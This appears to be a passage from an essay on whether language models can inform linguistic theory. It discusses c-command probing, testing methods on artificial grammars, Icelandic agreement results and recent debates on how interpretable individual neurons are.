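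Futrell and Mahowald also argue that language models can succeed only because language is compressible, and they borrow an illustration from Stephen Wolfram. The fraction 3227/555 is 5.8144144144…, with 144 repeating forever, so anyone who notices the pattern can tell that the millionth decimal digit is 4 without working out the others. The digits of pi have no such visible pattern, yet a short program generates them all. A network trained only to predict the next digit would almost certainly fail to discover that program, so a short description can exist and still be hard to find. Good prediction is therefore evidence that language has some structure, but a model could predict poorly even if that structure exists.

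The real-patterns view explains how a simple rule can be true of a messy system. It doesn't settle how much of language such rules cover, because a few universal principles and ten thousand constructions could both be real patterns. Futrell and Mahowald expect some of the important patterns to lie outside grammar as linguists have usually defined it. They compare language models to steam engines, which the physicist Sadi Carnot studied for practical reasons in the 1820s. His work led to the concept of entropy, which became fundamental to physics.

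In *The language of real patterns*, the philosophers Nefdt and Ladyman question how well the idea applies to language. According to Futrell and Mahowald's reply, Nefdt and Ladyman suggest that the account may have simplicity and complexity the wrong way round, and cite the Game of Life, a standard example of real patterns. In this game, each square of a grid is on or off, and a simple rule about its neighbours determines its next state. Complicated shapes form and travel across the grid. A simple rule therefore underlies complex patterns, whereas in Futrell and Mahowald's account a messy mechanism underlies a simple grammar.

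They answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so probably no particular thing in their heads is this belief. Attributing the belief to them still helps us predict what they will say.

The choice of comparison affects what researchers should expect from interpretability. If language resembles the Game of Life, researchers who examine the mechanism closely enough should find the simple rules. If grammar resembles belief, they will find only approximate versions of its rules inside a network, and will have to work out the exact versions from what speakers and models do. The philosopher Raphaël Millière is more hopeful than Futrell and Mahowald that interpretability can identify the particular algorithm a model uses. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models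 of language?*, consider language models good scientific models of some aspects of language, insofar as they capture what is possible in it.

### Whether language is too complex for human theory

Some AI researchers doubt that people can understand such systems at all. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald quote a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago. They also quote Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), who suggest that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp.

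Futrell and Mahowald answer that linguists already have the kind of theories these researchers consider impossible. The theories predict which new sentences people will accept and how much languages vary, and researchers have used them to study brains and language models.

This is a good answer to the claim that complex behaviour never has a simple explanation, but it is less convincing about regularities that linguists have not yet found. People tend to notice the simplest regularities first, so the success of existing theories doesn't guarantee that the rest of language is equally orderly. Hinton's inference also has a weakness, because people can overlook a simple rule for a long time. Mathematicians studied knots for generations before anyone defined the natural slope, even though its definition fits on one line.

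### A thought experiment about c-command

Researchers may search a language model for a structure and not find it. Futrell and Mahowald discuss this case with a thought experiment about *c-command*, a relation that many linguistic theories rely on.

Linguists often draw a sentence as a tree in which phrases divide into smaller phrases and finally into words. A word or phrase c-commands whatever it directly combines with to form a larger phrase, and everything inside that.

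The sentence "The mother of the girl admired herself" divides into "the mother of the girl" and "admired herself". The first part is joined directly to the second, so it c-commands "herself", which is inside the second. "The girl" is joined only to "of", so it does not c-command "herself". A word like "herself" has to refer to something that c-commands it. This explains why "herself" refers to the mother and not the girl, even though "girl" is the nearer noun.

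Futrell and Mahowald imagine a method that represents every pair of words in a sentence using a model's activations. In these representations, one unit is positive whenever the first word c-commands the second, and negative whenever it does not. They stress that no real experiment would give such a clean result. If one did, they would draw four conclusions:

- C-command is useful for processing English.
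- A learner can acquire it with little built-in knowledge of language.
- Researchers can use the method to test rival theories about which relations matter most.
- The model provides a hypothesis about how a network of neurons, such as the brain, could represent c-command.

As with any probe, researchers would have to change the unit's value and see whether the model's predictions change before accepting the first conclusion.

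If a search for c-command in a model found nothing, Futrell and Mahowald see three possible explanations. The model may represent c-command in a way the method missed. People may depend on c-command while models do not. Or neither people nor models may need it, in which case linguists would need another account of sentences with "herself".

### Testing the method on a planted rule

Researchers can find out how often a method misses things by using it where they know the answer. They can write an artificial language that contains the rule they are looking for, much as Ahuja and colleagues wrote theirs to study agreement, and proceed as follows:

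1. Generate text from a grammar in which words like "herself" obey c-command, and similar text from a grammar in which they refer to the nearest noun.
2. Train several networks on each text.
3. Test them on new sentences and keep the networks that follow the intended rule.
4. Search all of these for c-command, and count how often the method finds it in each group.

If the method rarely finds c-command in the networks that follow it, a failed search in a language model means little. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that a language model does or doesn't represent c-command, and that the method wrongly reports it in 5% of networks that lack it. If d is the share of cases in which the method finds c-command where it exists, then after a failed search

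probability that the model represents c-command = (1 − d) / [(1 − d) + 0.95]

| How often the method finds c-command where it exists | Probability that it exists after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 20% | 46% |

In the last row, the failed search has hardly changed the original estimate of 50%.

Networks can learn many kinds of planted rule. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* treats this as a reason to reject language models as models of people, but it also lets researchers test the method on rules unlike those of any real language. A method that works on a small network and a tidy artificial language may still fail on a large model trained on ordinary text. A network's output can also follow c-command while the network computes something else, just as the transformer that predicted orbits did so without computing Newton's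 laws. For a stricter test, researchers can set the weights of a small network by hand, so that they know how it computes its output.

They can also repeat the search with another method, as Kumon and Yanaka did for sentences with gaps. But trying more methods raises the chance of a false success. Futrell and Mahowald warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that is not in the model, so they should first check that each new method finds nothing in networks trained on the nearest-noun rule.

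### When the model differs from people

Even a reliable method may fail to find a rule because the model never learned it. Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson describe a case from Icelandic in their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article. They asked native speakers and language models to judge sentences that require a certain kind of gender agreement within a noun phrase. Speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best model was 57% accurate, and almost all the models did worse than chance.

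The researchers found no exceptions to the rule in a large collection of Icelandic text, and they estimate that children master it after hearing at most 20 million words, so it is about as clear as rules of grammar get. Those models were among the best of 2024, and newer ones may do better. Someone who searched the 2024 models for the rule would probably have found nothing, and would have been wrong to conclude that Icelandic has no such rule. Researchers can guard against this mistake by checking that a model's output follows a rule before they look for the rule inside the model.

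A model may also reach the right answers in a different way than people do. *Are Language Models Models?* (Resnik, 2026) argues that language models are good tools but that calling them cognitive models overstates the case. As Futrell and Mahowald recount, Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. He also points out that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot from sharks they could examine closely. That is true, but finding no echolocation in the sharks would not show that dolphins don't use it.

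Comparing several models helps with this problem. Suppose models with different designs and training data all interpret "herself" correctly, and a reliable method finds c-command in some of them but not in others. Then a system can get these sentences right without c-command, and the models alone can't show whether people represent it. If none of the models represents c-command, the case for it in people is somewhat weaker, but the models may all share a shortcut that people don't use.

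To decide whether people need c-command, linguists have to check speakers' judgments. They can work out what rule the models follow instead and look for sentences where the two rules give different answers. A model's rule might be that a word like "herself" always refers to the subject of its clause. This works for the example with the mother of the girl, but not for "Mary told Tom about himself", where "himself" refers to Tom, who is not the subject. In a standard tree for this sentence, "Tom" c-commands "himself". If the rule taken from the models were shorter than c-command and predicted speakers' judgments as well as c-command does in many such cases, linguists would have a good reason to replace c-command.

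### How much opacity comes from poor tools

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay claiming that researchers had blamed networks for failures caused mostly by their own tools. He had earlier helped spread the view that a network's units, or neurons, often combine unrelated concepts. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes how pessimistic the field had been. Chris Olah of Anthropic had said that much of a neural network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

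Cammarata's main example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as a neuron with two unrelated meanings. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes. According to the Hindustan Times, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he later revised the essay to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

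He then returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of them. With newer AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling margin of error is about four percentage points.

How strictly researchers define a meaning matters much more. The 2023 project had GPT-4 write and score a description of each neuron, much as Simon and Zou did with Claude for protein features. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 descriptions, for about 0.3% of the neurons, scored at least 0.8. The 1.7% figure must come from a looser standard, and having "one main meaning" may be looser still. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns against comparing the 1.7% with Cammarata's estimate of roughly 90%, which is for a newer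 model, Qwen3-32B, and counts "neuron poles" with one main job. Cammarata himself calls that estimate preliminary.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of Cammarata's examples still look like mixtures. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that researchers can be sure they fully understand what a neuron does, since it may play a different role in combination with other neurons.

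Cammarata's explanation for the apparent mixtures makes Nanda's complaint about definitions easier to understand. He thinks that a neuron starts with one meaning and develops related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". We can call this one meaning with branches or several meanings with a shared history. Other cases are clearer, such as a neuron in a larger model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they contained "pr" words.

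Cases like this one support the suspicion that some searches fail because of their method, which leaves the researcher unable to recognise a regularity that is there. They don't show how often this happens, and a technical paper with the full evidence has not yet appeared. Nanda's point about combinations is especially important for grammar because agreement and c-command are relations between words. A linguist who knew that one neuron responds to plural nouns and another to verbs would still have to find out how the model connects them.

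Even if Cammarata is right, a readable model need not be simple. One of the neurons he describes tracks the feeling of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, and he says that neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common. A complete account of GPT-2 XL might then be a dictionary with some 300,000 entries, each easy to understand. Sutton could take this as confirmation that the contents of minds are complex. A linguist looking for simple structure would still have to find out whether a much smaller set of rules could replace most of the entries.
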